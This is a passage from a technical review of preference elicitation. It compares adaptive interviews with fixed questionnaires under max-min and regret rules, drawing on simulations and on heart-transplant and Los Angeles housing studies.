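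Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, use a simpler rule. They scale money and utility from 0 to 1 and assume the utility curve u is increasing and concave, with a slope of at most L. The adviser offers a choice between a sure amount r and a lottery that pays 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Preferring the sure amount means u(r) ≥ p. The adviser sets r where the highest and lowest possible values of u(r) are furthest apart, and p halfway between those values.

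If L is 10, the gap is largest at r = 0.1, where utility could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. The first question is therefore whether the agent would rather have a tenth of the top prize for certain or a 55 per cent chance of the whole prize. Either answer halves the range at that point. An older method, random utility split, picks r at random. If it picked 0.7, where utility is already known to lie between 0.7 and 1, the answer would reveal much less.

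Chen, Liu and Xu prove that their rule eventually finds the true curve if the answers are error-free. They know of no such proof for the random method or the modified polyhedral method.

### How many questions would it take?

An adviser would like to know beforehand how many questions the interview will need. Most of the methods so far only let the adviser assess the result afterwards, by measuring the remaining set or calculating the remaining regret.

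Wei and colleagues get a bound in advance by choosing the cuts before the questions. Their adviser finds the smallest ball that contains the uncertainty set and makes a round of mutually perpendicular cuts through its centre. It then constructs two options for each cut. To cut at w = 0.75, for example, it could offer (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.75). The first has 0.25 more efficiency and 0.75 less fairness, so an agent prefers it only if w is above 0.75.

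With N attributes whose weights sum to 1, a round takes N − 1 questions. The remaining weights fit in a ball whose radius is at most

√(1 − 1/(N − 1))

times the previous one. With three attributes, the adviser can be sure of halving the radius after four questions. With the 17 attributes of the housing study, a round takes 16 questions and is certain to reduce the radius by only about 3 per cent. Halving it could take 22 rounds, or 352 questions.

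The bound for maximum utility split is even less useful for planning. Under this bound, the error before question m is less than 40L·log₂(m)/m. With L = 10, this is above 1, the largest possible error, until the adviser has asked about 4,900 questions. Both methods may do far better in practice, but these bounds are little help in predicting the error in a ten-question interview.

In their heart-transplant paper, Zilberstein and colleagues look for a limit on the number of questions that is known before any are asked. The paper also shows why no method can learn many weights from a few answers. Each comparison has at most three possible answers, so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different records. If there are more clearly different weight vectors than records, at least two vectors must produce the same record, and the adviser can't tell them apart. The table compares bounds for learning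 d weights to within a distance ε, omitting constant factors and assuming error-free answers.

| Method | Growth in the number of questions |
|---|---|
| Any method, in the worst case | at least d·log(1/ε) |
| Attribute-wise binary search | at most d·log(d/ε) |
| Coordinate-wise cuts | at most d²·log(1/ε) |
| Iterative sieving, on average | at most d²·log²(1/ε)·log(d·log(1/ε)) |
| Cuts through the analytic centre | no advance bound |

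Whatever the adviser asks, one of the two answers leaves at least half the volume of the set of possible weights. Because the 17 weights sum to 1, the set has 16 dimensions, and a copy half as wide in every direction has 1/65,536 of its volume. Shrinking the set that far takes at least 16 answers in the worst case. After ten answers, the adviser can't know all the weights even roughly, but it may know enough to choose a policy.

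### How the heart-transplant study learned the weights

Zilberstein and colleagues wanted to learn how much weight people give to six outcomes of a heart allocation system: years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, the overall transplant rate, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance that hearts travel. Their method combines two ways of choosing questions.

The first phase uses up to 30 cuts through the analytic centre. The adviser creates two hypothetical results that are equally good under its current estimate and differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. This usually shrinks the set of possible weights quickly but can stall before reaching the target accuracy.

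The second phase, iterative sieving, has a bound on its expected number of questions. If every hypothetical result is a vector of length 1, a person's favourite is the one that points in the same direction as her weights, so finding her favourite also finds her weights. The adviser covers all possible directions with a fine grid, which had millions of points in this study. In each round, it draws a random sample of the remaining points, has the person sort the sample through pairwise comparisons, and uses the order to remove points that can't be her favourite. Each round removes at least half of the remaining points on average.

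Twenty-six people completed the study. The method needed an average of 39.8 questions, with a range of 17 to 74, to reach its target of ε = 0.05. People who quit did so after an average of 8.3 questions, and Zilberstein and colleagues removed them from the study. An adviser using one-step look-ahead would have had a recommendation for those people too, though the study's goal was to learn weights rather than choose from a list.

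The learned weights were less reliable than the target suggests. Each person answered ten further questions, and the weights predicted 80 per cent of the answers that expressed a clear preference. If the weights had been within 0.05 of the truth and every answer had been correct, no clear preference could have contradicted the weights by more than about 0.07, but about 6 per cent did so by more than 0.1. Some answers must have been wrong, or a weighted sum didn't fully describe what these people wanted.

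Zilberstein and colleagues analyse errors. In the sieving phase, the adviser combines many comparisons to prove that a point can't be the favourite, and small errors can add up. To limit this, it can rely only on proofs that give the comparisons a limited total weight. However, it may then remove fewer points per round, and the original bound on the number of questions no longer automatically applies.

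### Deciding well or learning the weights

Zilberstein and colleagues object to using regret to measure what the adviser has learned. A small regret over one set of policies doesn't mean that the weights are accurate, and regret may be larger over another set. For example, after "A over B", A has a regret of 0 against B, although w could be as low as 0.5. If F then becomes available, the regret of A rises to 0.4, because F is worth 0.9.

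This matters for heart transplants because the feasible policies change with the patients, donor supply and medical practice. The researchers also wanted to average many people's weights and have a computer design a new policy to fit the average. Accurate weights can serve all these purposes, whereas a good choice from one fixed list may not help with the next list. Wei and colleagues give a similar reason from product design, where a firm needs to know at least whether customers want more or less of each feature.

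However, learning the weights uses questions on distinctions that may never affect a decision, which is a serious drawback if the official will answer only about ten.

The transplant results give some support to both sides. Measured by the average of the learned weights, the current US policy achieved 66 per cent of what was possible with perfect foresight, and the policy designed for those weights achieved 95 per cent. But a simple policy that always chose the patient predicted to gain the most years of life achieved 92 per cent without using the weights. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on knowing the weights accurately, though the researchers needed some estimate of them to discover this.

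The two aims are closer than the dispute suggests. Zilberstein and colleagues show that if the adviser calculates regret over every possible result of length 1, it is also measuring how well it knows the weights. Let u be the true weights and û the estimate, both of length 1. The best result is u itself, which is worth u·u = 1, and the recommendation û is worth u·û. The loss is

1 − u·û = ½‖u − û‖²,

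or half the squared distance between them. A worst-case regret of 0.00125 over all these results therefore guarantees that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true weights.

How much the adviser has to learn thus depends on how many options it includes in the recommendation set. If the housing authority expects to revise its policies, the adviser could add plausible future policies to the 25 and choose questions that keep regret low across all of them. It can also keep the official's answers, because the uncertainty set is still valid as long as her preferences haven't changed. A new policy may invalidate the old regret figure, but the adviser can recalculate it and ask more questions only if regret has become too high.

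## When can asking, or adapting the questions, raise the guarantee at all?

The best interview can't guarantee less than the best fixed questionnaire of the same length, because the adviser could always ask the questionnaire's questions regardless of the answers. But the best interview is usually too hard to compute, and an adviser who looks only one question ahead can do worse than a questionnaire. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Greedy versus Non-adaptive Greedy for Influence Maximization*, found the same problem in marketing, where a firm gives free products to a few people and hopes that others in their network will adopt them. A greedy firm picks people one at a time, always choosing the person who adds the most expected adopters. In some networks, a greedy firm that watched who had adopted before each pick reached only about 63 per cent as many people as one that picked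 everyone in advance. Chen, Peng and colleagues explain that feedback can make the choices more short-sighted. They also prove that the loss can't be larger than this in the networks they study, but their proof concerns average results and doesn't extend to worst-case guarantees.

### Three options, two questions

The following example, which is not from the literature, reuses the options X, Y and Z. Each scores 1 on its own attribute and 0 on the other two. Their values are u₁, u₂ and u₃, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The official makes no errors for now, and the adviser uses the max-min rule.

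Without questions, every option guarantees 0. Asking one question doesn't raise the guarantee. If the official picks X over Y, all the weight could still be on Z's attribute, so X guarantees 0. Z also guarantees 0, because its attribute could have a weight of 0.

Two questions are enough to guarantee 1/3 if the adviser can see the first answer before choosing the second question. The adviser asks "X or Y?" and then compares the winner with Z. The winner of the second comparison is worth at least as much as each of the other options, so it is worth at least 1/3. No plan can guarantee more, because the weights might all be equal.

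Two fixed questions guarantee nothing, because they leave out one pair. If they are "X or Y?" and "X or Z?", the adversary can reject X both times, and the adviser can't tell whether the weight is on Y or Z. A third fixed question, "Y or Z?", would raise the guarantee to 1/3. On the normalized scale, two adaptive questions therefore score 1 and two fixed questions score 0, the largest possible difference.

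With J options of this kind, an interview needs J − 1 questions, since every option except the winner has to lose once. A questionnaire needs all J(J − 1)/2 pairs, because if it leaves one out, the adversary can let both options in that pair win all their other comparisons. For ten options, an interview needs 9 questions and a questionnaire needs 45. *Sorting in One and Two Rounds using t-Comparators* (2024) uses a similar argument to prove that ranking a list with one fixed round of comparisons requires every pair.

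An adviser that has to print its questions can still get much of the benefit of adapting them by sending out two questionnaires. The first could split the ten options into groups of three, three, two and two, and ask about every pair within each group, which takes eight questions. The second would compare every pair of the four winners, which takes six more, for a total of 14. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (2023) describes earlier work on finding a nearly best item among n when answers may be wrong. The number of comparisons that method needs grows roughly as n² with one round, n^(4/3) with two and n^(8/7) with three, so adding the second round saves the most.

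The example is extreme because an answer about X and Y reveals nothing about how either compares with Z. Real policies share attributes, so an answer about one pair usually narrows the possible answers about others.

### Why looking one question ahead can fail

Look-ahead gives every possible first question in this example a score of 0, so an adviser that stopped when the next question scored 0 would ask nothing. If the adviser asks a first question anyway, look-ahead happens to choose the second one correctly. After "X over Y", it picks "X or Z?", which scores 1/3, over "Y or Z?", which scores 0.

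Choosing the question with the highest score can fail completely when there is a fourth option, V, that has its own attribute. After "X over Y", every second question scores 0, including "X or Y?" again. Software that settles ties by taking the first pair on its list could repeat that question forever and never guarantee more than 0, while six fixed questions, one for each pair, would guarantee 1/4. Forbidding repeats prevents this, but the adviser can still waste a question. It might next ask "Y or Z?", although Y has already lost. If Z wins, V, X and Z are all still unbeaten, and the adviser needs four questions in total when three would have been enough.

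In Vayanos and colleagues' simulations, the first question usually raised the guarantee, so complete ties are probably uncommon when options share attributes. But ties are one case of a more general difficulty. Look-ahead works best when questions have diminishing returns, so that each one adds less the more the adviser already knows. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that the value of information for a decision need not follow this pattern, because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. In the three-option example, the first question adds nothing and the second adds 1/3.

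Diminishing returns also limit how much adapting can gain. The adaptivity gap is the worst-case ratio of the best adaptive plan's value to the best fixed plan's. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) gives a gap of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, for a broad class of problems with diminishing returns. The three-option example has no finite ratio because the fixed plan guarantees 0.

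The gap between fixed and adaptive plans can also be large when measured by the number of questions needed to reach a goal, rather than by the value of a fixed number of questions. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) gives a problem with diminishing returns in which the best fixed plan needs more tests than the best adaptive one by a factor that grows like n/log n, where n is the number of available tests. In the example with J options, the factor is J/2.

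One remedy is to look further ahead. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) considers experiments that are worth little when run once but much more when repeated, and suggests choosing the number of repeats with the highest average value per experiment. But repeating "X or Y?" would be useless here. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) also warns that considering repeats of one action may not be enough when a decision depends on combining different pieces of information. The adviser would have to consider pairs of different questions, which is much slower.

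Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, offer a less demanding remedy that scores questions differently. They group the possibilities by the decision each calls for, then choose the question expected to separate the most pairs from different groups, weighting each pair by the product of its members' probabilities.

The three options have six possible rankings, two with each option on top. If all six are equally likely, twelve pairs of rankings disagree about the best option. The answer "X over Y" eliminates at least one ranking from ten of those pairs, so the question scores well although the guarantee is still 0. Asking the same question again would score 0. For error-free answers, Golovin and colleagues prove that their method needs, on average, at most 2·ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible method, where p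 is the probability of the least likely ranking. With six equally likely rankings, that factor is about 4.6, which is a loose bound for a problem that takes two questions.

The method needs probabilities, which a set-based adviser is meant to avoid, but the adviser could limit their use to breaking ties. Inaccurate probabilities might then waste a question, but they could not make the final guarantee false, because the adviser would still calculate it over the whole uncertainty set.

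### How errors reduce the benefit

Suppose the official picks X over Y and then Z over X, and the inconsistency budget Γ is 0.1. The adviser recommends Z. The adversary does the most harm by spending the whole budget on the last answer. X can then be worth 0.1 more than Z, and Y can be worth as much as X, because the answer "X over Y" allows them to be equal. The weights are about 0.367, 0.367 and 0.267, so Z guarantees only 0.267. In general, the guarantee is

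(1 − 2Γ)/3, as long as Γ is at most 1/2.

If X had won both comparisons, the adviser would have compared it directly with each rival, and the guarantee would have been (1 − Γ)/3, or 0.3.

Three fixed questions do no better than two in the worst case. The adversary can answer in a cycle, which again leaves a guarantee of 0.267. Three questions may do slightly worse, because the rule based on random shocks allows more error for three questions than for two. An error budget of 0.1 would rise to about 0.122, and the guarantee would fall to 0.252.

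Errors also make the order of the questions matter. Consider ten options, each with its own attribute, and a budget of 0.1. The adviser could compare the winner so far with each new option in turn. In the worst case, the last option wins, and all nine others might be worth 0.1 more than it, which leaves a guarantee of 0.01. The adviser could instead run a knockout tournament with five options in each half. An error in the final then affects only the five options in the losing half, and the guarantee is 0.05. Both plans use nine questions, but every question before the last scores 0, so look-ahead can't distinguish between the plans early on.

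Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, study how errors build up when a person compares two items correctly if their values differ by more than δ, but may answer either way otherwise. Suppose a list of n items starts in reverse order with steps of δ. A sorting method that compares only neighbours may then get every answer wrong and leave the worst item on top, (n − 1)δ below the best.

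Asking about every pair and choosing the item with the most wins is much safer, because the chosen item is never more than 2δ below the best. If Y is more than 2δ below X, then X beats Y and everything that Y beats, so X has more wins. No method without random choices can guarantee a gap smaller than 2δ, because when three items worth 0, δ and 2δ produce a cycle, the adviser can't tell which is which and may pick the worst.

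Ajtai and colleagues also give an adaptive method that achieves 2δ with at most 2n^(3/2) comparisons. For 1,000 items, this is about 63,000, while comparing every pair would take 499,500. For ten items, the bound is 63, which is more than the 45 possible pairs, so it doesn't guarantee fewer comparisons. They prove that the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as n^(4/3) for this accuracy, whereas n − 1 would be enough if every answer were correct.

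### When the adviser can mix options

All of this assumes that the adviser must recommend X, Y or Z as it stands. Suppose it can also recommend a mixture, such as choosing one of the three at random. With a weighted sum, an equal mixture is worth

(u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3 = 1/3,

whatever the weights are. The adviser can therefore guarantee 1/3 without asking anything, and no number of questions can raise this.

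Vayanos and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the recommendation set is convex, which means that it includes every mixture of its members. Their proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which in this case gives

max over x in R [ min over u in U of u·x ] = min over u in U [ max over x in R of u·x ].

On the left, the adviser recommends without knowing the weights, while on the right it knows them, but the adversary has chosen the weights that make the best option worth least. Since the two sides are equal, knowing the weights does not raise the worst-case guarantee. Whatever the adviser asks, the adversary can answer as an official with those weights would. In the example, that official values all three attributes equally and gets 1/3 from any option.

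The theorem is also useful to an adviser that can't mix options. For any weights, the best mixture is worth no more than the best single option, so the right-hand side is the same with or without mixtures. The guarantee of the best mixture is therefore an upper limit on what any series of questions could guarantee for single options. The adviser can calculate this limit with one linear program before the interview. If the limit is barely above the guarantee without questions, no choice of questions can raise a max-min adviser's guarantee by much.

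A question can reduce minimax regret without raising the guaranteed utility. In the example with options A and B, worth w and 1 − w, an equal mixture is always worth 1/2. An official with w = 1 could have had 1, so the mixture's maximum regret is 1/2, and no other mixture has a lower one. After the answer "A over B", the adviser can recommend A with a regret of 0, but the guaranteed utility is still 1/2.

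The two rules respond differently because their worst cases are different kinds of official. For max-min, the worst case is an official for whom even the best choice is worth little, and knowing her weights doesn't change that. For regret, it is an official who strongly prefers an option that the adviser didn't recommend. Her answers help, since the regret is always 0 once the weights are known. In mathematical terms, Vayanos and colleagues explain that regret is not a concave function of the weights, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply.

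The table gives the worst-case results for X, Y and Z with error-free answers.

| Questions | Guarantee, single options | Regret, single options | Guarantee, mixtures allowed | Regret, mixtures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two, fixed | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two, adaptive | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Three, fixed | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Switching to regret doesn't by itself solve the problem with look-ahead. If the adviser can recommend only single options, the first question leaves regret at 1. With mixtures, regret falls from 2/3 to 1/2 after the first question and to 0 after the second.

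### What this means for the choice of rule

Statisticians have made the same complaint about max-min for decades. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) cites Leonard Savage's 1951 objection that, under this rule, sometimes "no amount of relevant experimentation should deter the actor" from behaving as if completely ignorant. It also says that max-min commonly ignores trial data when choosing between medical treatments. According to *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025), max-min often rates all treatment policies as equally good, so a growing number of researchers use minimax regret instead.

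Minimising the largest regret generally makes better use of trial data. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) reports that, in common settings, this is close to choosing the treatment with the best average result in the trial. However, *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) shows that regret may be just as uninformative when the aim is to improve a quantile, such as the median outcome, rather than the average.

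The housing authority could in principle mix policies by using one in some of Los Angeles County's eight service planning areas and another in the rest, but it might reasonably refuse to treat people differently according to where they live. If it refuses, both max-min and regret give it a reason to ask questions. If it accepts mixing, regret is the better rule for choosing questions, because under max-min no question improves the worst case.

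Real answers can still help a max-min adviser without contradicting the theorem. In the earlier example with A, B and C, an official who picks C over A raises the guarantee to 0.9, compared with 0.5 from an equal mixture of A and B. An official who wants the protection of max-min could therefore have the adviser choose questions by regret and make the final recommendation by max-min. With a fixed budget for errors, her answers could raise the guarantee but never lower it.

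### Counting what the answers can distinguish

The two formats also differ in how many parts the answers can divide the uncertainty set into. With one unknown weight, each question cuts the line from 0 to 1 at a point. K fixed cuts leave K + 1 intervals. An interview can put each new cut inside the interval that remains, so K questions can distinguish 2^K intervals. With ten questions, that is 11 intervals for the fixed format and 1,024 for the interview.

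Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, compare this kind of search to an eye test. The patient says only whether each lens is better or worse than the last, but the doctor can choose among millions of prescriptions after a handful of answers. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) uses the search for a threshold on a line to prove that a fixed plan can require exponentially more questions than an adaptive one.

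With more attributes, fixed questions catch up, because each new cut can pass through many of the existing parts. In d dimensions, K cuts can create at most

1 + K + K(K − 1)/2 + … + C(K, d)

regions, where C(K, d) is the number of ways to choose d cuts out of K. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes one dimension, so three attributes give d = 2.

| Attributes | Most regions from ten fixed questions | Most regions from ten adaptive questions |
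|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 176 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 638 | 1,024 |
| 11 or more | 1,024 | 1,024 |

By this measure, with the housing study's 17 attributes, an interview does no better than ten well-placed fixed questions. The fixed questions may not reach the maximum, because the adviser can compare only existing policies and because some cuts may not cross inside the uncertainty set.

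Errors reduce the numbers further. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) studies binary search when each answer is wrong with a fixed probability p. Finding the right place among n needs about log₂(n)/I(p) questions on average, where I(p) is the information in one answer, measured in bits:

I(p) = 1 + p·log₂(p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

If 13 per cent of answers are wrong, roughly the rate that Boerstler and colleagues found on hard moral choices, each answer carries about 0.44 bits. Ten answers then give about as much information as 4.4 error-free ones, and can distinguish around 21 intervals instead of the 1,024 that ten error-free answers could. These figures are rough because the formula is most accurate for long searches and people make more errors as the options get closer in value.

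The number of regions also doesn't show whether they are useful. Two fixed questions about X, Y and Z divide the possible weights into four regions, just as two adaptive questions do. Every region from the adaptive questions has a single best option, but one of the regions from the fixed questions contains both officials who would choose Y and officials who would choose Z, and the adviser has no question left to separate them.

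Jamieson and Nowak find a large advantage for adaptive questions even with several attributes, but their goal is to rank all n options. An interview needs a number of questions proportional to d·log n on average, while a list of pairs drawn at random in advance must include almost all possible pairs. With 25 options and d = 2, their formula implies that the list would need at least 213 of the 300 pairs for an even chance of fixing the ranking. The housing authority has to find only one good policy, so it can leave most of that ranking unknown. An interview helps because the adviser can use the remaining questions to compare policies that could still be best.

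## How do adaptive and fixed questions compare in simulation?

In theory, waiting for each answer before choosing the next question can raise the adviser's guarantee from the minimum to the maximum, or leave it unchanged. To see how much it helps on more ordinary problems, Vayanos and colleagues tested their methods on random options and then on the Los Angeles housing policies. They simulated all the respondents, so they knew the true weights and could check each recommendation against them.

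### The tests on random options

Vayanos and colleagues tested the max-min rule on seven combinations of the number of options, the number of attributes and the size of the errors. Each option was a random point on a sphere of radius ten, with one dimension per attribute. The adviser began by allowing each weight to take any value between −1 and 1. It set the budget Γ by the rule for random shocks, with p = 90 per cent, and asked between one and ten questions.

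Vayanos and colleagues compared their fixed questionnaires with 50 random ones of each length, because they knew of no other method for choosing a whole questionnaire at once. For the interviews, they simulated 50 agents whose utility vectors were random points on a sphere of radius one and whose errors were normally distributed. They compared one-step look-ahead with random questions and four published methods: the polyhedral method of Toubia, Hauser and Simester, its later probabilistic version, the method of Bertsimas and O'Hair, and the ellipsoidal method of Sauré and Vielma.

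The table shows normalized worst-case utility averaged over the random data sets, where 0 is the value with no questions and 1 is the value with known weights.

| Questions | Fixed, optimized | Fixed, random | Interview, look-ahead | Interview, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.58 (ellipsoidal) |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.26 (Bertsimas and O'Hair) |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.36 (random) |
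| 10 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.54 (random) |

In both formats, choosing questions carefully was much better than choosing them at random. Look-ahead guaranteed more after one question than random questions did after ten. Most of its improvement came in the first four or five questions, which is useful if the official may lose patience.

### What a score of 0.91 means

After ten look-ahead questions, the adviser recommended an agent's fourth choice on average, and the worst-served of the 50 agents got roughly their fourteenth. The lists averaged at least 38 options, so these results are decent, but they aren't close to perfect, even though a score of 0.91 makes them sound so.

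The box is probably part of the reason. No answer can remove the vector of zeros from it, so no option can guarantee more than 0. Even an adviser that knew the weights could guarantee no more than 0 across the whole box, so the top of the scale is also at most 0. A score of 1 therefore means, at best, that the recommendation can't have a negative value for the agent.

Suppose there is one attribute, with an unknown weight u between −1 and 1, and three options that have values 1, −1 and 0.1 on it. With no questions, the adviser recommends the option with value 0.1, which guarantees −0.1. It then asks the agent to compare the other two, and the agent prefers the one with value 1. So u is at least 0, and the options with values 1 and 0.1 both guarantee 0. This question raises the score from 0 to 1, but the two options tie under the max-min rule, even though one is worth ten times as much as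 the other for any positive u.

The same reasoning may explain how a single question could reach 0.62. If two options are exact opposites, x and −x, an agent who prefers x must have u·x ≥ 0, so x immediately has the highest possible guarantee. Random points on a sphere include some nearly opposite pairs. Real policies are usually much more alike, so one question about them would probably achieve less.

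### Why 0.91 against 0.78 is not the value of adapting

The 0.13 difference between the two scores after ten questions may overstate the benefit of adapting. The offline score is the lowest guarantee over all 1,024 possible answer patterns, while the online score is the lowest among 50 simulated agents. Those agents can produce at most 50 patterns, less than 5 per cent of the total, and some of the missing patterns may be worse. With one question there are only two patterns, 50 agents will almost certainly produce both, and the two scores agree at 0.62.

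Random questions don't adapt in either the offline or the online test, so the difference between their scores shows how much the measure matters. A single random question scored 0.25 offline and 0.05 online. The online score is probably lower because different agents faced different random questions, so the lowest score also reflects the least lucky question, whereas the offline score is an average over questionnaires.

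The offline questions also came from the greedy shortcut. With four questions about ten options, the greedy questionnaire fell 0.096 short of the best one. A loss of that size would account for most of the 0.13.

Both problems make look-ahead seem better than it is, relative to the best fixed questionnaire. A third problem can make adaptive questioning in general seem worse than it is, because look-ahead is only one way to choose questions adaptively and a better planned interview might guarantee more.

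A fair test would give both formats the same options, error budget and recommendation rule. It would also follow look-ahead through every possible sequence of answers. For ten questions, this means choosing 1,023 questions. That would take about 17 minutes per data set at one second each, or about ten hours at the 35 seconds the offline method needed for its first question.

This test should use the best possible fixed questionnaire, which limits the test to small problems. Four questions about ten options would be a good start, since the best fixed guarantee is already known to be 0.879 and look-ahead would have only 16 answer patterns to cover. For larger problems, adapting would have a proven advantage if look-ahead's true worst case exceeded the upper limit on the best fixed guarantee from an unfinished run of the exact method.

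Testing the fixed questionnaire on the same 50 agents would also help. The offline score describes only the worst pattern, and most agents would probably do better. The average would be useful too for an adviser that doesn't expect respondents to behave like adversaries.

### Rivals with other aims

Random questioning was the best competing method after ten questions, which suggests that something is wrong with the comparison. Between the first and tenth questions, the original polyhedral method's score fell from 0.35 to 0.25, and the ellipsoidal method's fell from 0.58 to 0.50. If an adviser recommends by max-min, more answers should normally raise its guarantee, apart from small losses as the error budget grows.

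Vayanos and colleagues let each method recommend by its own rule, and most of the rivals don't use max-min. The polyhedral method, for example, recommends the option that is best at the analytic centre of the uncertainty set. That option may do very badly for weights near the edge of the set, in which case its guarantee is low even if the questions were good. The scores therefore depend on both the quality of the questions and the recommendation rule. The researchers could have separated the two by applying max-min to every rival's answers, since the answers to any method's questions define an uncertainty set.

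Bertsimas and O'Hair's method does recommend by max-min, but it reached only 0.40, less than random questions did. This is better evidence that questions designed to cut the set evenly can be poor at raising a guarantee.

True rank is a more neutral measure, since every method is meant to recommend something the agent likes. The table gives the results after ten questions.

| Method | Lowest guarantee | Average true rank | Worst true rank |
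|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | 0.91 | 4.32 | 13.86 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.50 | 4.00 | 19.43 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral | 0.28 | 5.73 | 27.29 |
| Polyhedral | 0.25 | 6.71 | 28.43 |
| Random questions | 0.54 | 7.05 | 25.43 |
| Bertsimas and O'Hair | 0.40 | 7.82 | 29.86 |

After ten questions, the ellipsoidal method did slightly better than look-ahead for the average agent, with an average rank of 4.00 against 4.32, but clearly worse for the worst-served agent. One would expect this from a method that works with probabilities. Look-ahead was still ahead on average rank after nine questions, at 4.39 against 4.62, but the ellipsoidal method was improving faster, having started from 7.53 after five questions against look-ahead's 5.65. A longer interview might favour the ellipsoidal method further.

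Look-ahead did better on every measure in interviews of about five questions. With ten questions, the better choice depends on whether the priority is the result for the typical agent or for the worst-off one.

### Questions for max-min and questions for regret

Vayanos and colleagues repeated the tests with the regret rule on smaller data sets, because regret takes longer to compute. On the normalized regret scale, lower is better. Averaged over one to ten questions, the optimized questionnaires left a worst-case regret of 0.51 and random ones 0.66. In the interviews, look-ahead left 0.38, the ellipsoidal method 0.58 and random questions 0.77. (The paper credits its offline method with halving regret, but on these figures only the online method did so.)

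Look-ahead also had a better average true rank in these tests, 1.72 against 1.95 for the ellipsoidal method. These are averages over all ten interview lengths, so they don't show whether the ellipsoidal method matched look-ahead in the longer interviews, as it did under max-min.

In a separate test, Vayanos and colleagues chose fixed questions under each rule, then scored them under both rules. The test used one data set, with ten options, ten attributes and no errors.

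| Questions | Utility, max-min questions | Utility, regret questions | Regret, max-min questions | Regret, regret questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.642 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.620 | 0.532 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.712 | 0.566 | 0.522 |
| 8 | 0.879 | 0.816 | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.844 | 0.510 | 0.495 |

Each set of questions did better on the measure it was designed for, at all five lengths. By ten questions, the two sets had nearly the same regret, but the max-min questions still guaranteed noticeably more utility.

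However, the solver was limited to an hour per search, so these may not be the best questions under either rule. The max-min set of four questions fell the same 0.096 short of the best possible score, on what appears to be the same data. That shortfall is slightly larger than the difference between the two rules in the same row. The test supports choosing questions by the rule that matters to the official, but it gives little indication of how much she would lose by using the other one.

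In the last row, the ten max-min questions scored 0.912 for utility but left half of the original worst-case regret. Regret reaches 0 only when the adviser is certain that no other option is better, so it is the more informative figure for an official who wants to know how close she is to her best choice.

### The housing study

The housing study used records of 22,165 people from the Los Angeles system for tracking homelessness services. People entering the system typically answer a survey of 34 mostly yes-or-no questions, which produces a risk score from 0 to 17. A policy then allocates two kinds of help: permanent supportive housing, which comes with health care and other services, and rapid rehousing. Vayanos and colleagues used the records to estimate how 25 candidate policies would have performed on the 17 attributes. They then simulated officials who weighted these attributes differently,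 and chose the questions by regret.

The table gives normalized worst-case regret when the adviser assumed the correct σ, the standard deviation of the errors.

| Questions | σ = 0, fixed | σ = 0, interview | σ = 0.025, fixed | σ = 0.025, interview | σ = 0.05, fixed | σ = 0.05, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.898 | 0.816 | 0.937 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.537 | 0.780 | 0.547 | 0.934 | 0.607 |
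| 5 | 0.658 | 0.414 | 0.630 | 0.487 | 0.816 | 0.635 |
| 7 | 0.597 | 0.264 | 0.607 | 0.497 | 0.797 | 0.661 |
| 10 | 0.538 | 0.229 | 0.578 | 0.489 | 0.689 | 0.566 |

When the officials made no errors, three interview questions reduced regret as much as ten fixed questions. After ten questions, the interview was ahead by 0.31. Errors removed most of this lead, cutting it to 0.09 with σ = 0.025 and 0.12 with σ = 0.05, mainly because the interview then made little progress after two or three questions.

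This comparison is fairer than the one with random options. For a given assumed σ, the adviser would always choose the same fixed questionnaire, but its regret changed with the officials' true σ. With five questions and an assumed σ of 0.05, the regret was 0.925, 0.816 and 0.926 for true values of 0.045, 0.05 and 0.055. A worst case over all answer patterns wouldn't depend on the true σ, so the figures for fixed questionnaires must also come from simulated officials.

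The same numbers show that chance can move a result by about 0.1, which is as large as the interview's lead when there were errors. Averaging over the three true values of σ gives a slightly steadier estimate, in which the interview leads after ten questions by 0.13 with an assumed σ of 0.025 and by 0.14 with 0.05. From two questions onwards, the interview also had the lower regret in all 72 reported pairs of figures. The pairs aren't independent, but chance is unlikely to explain them all.

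The two formats are the same when there is only one question, so the regrets in the first row should match. They match when σ is 0, but not when there are errors. Perhaps the two runs used different error budgets or different simulated officials. In either case, some of the interview's lead in the noisy columns may not come from adapting.

The officials' own rankings suggest a larger benefit. The next table shows the worst results among these rankings after ten questions, again with the correct σ.

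| σ | True regret, fixed | True regret, interview | True rank, fixed | True rank, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.025 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 15 | 7 |

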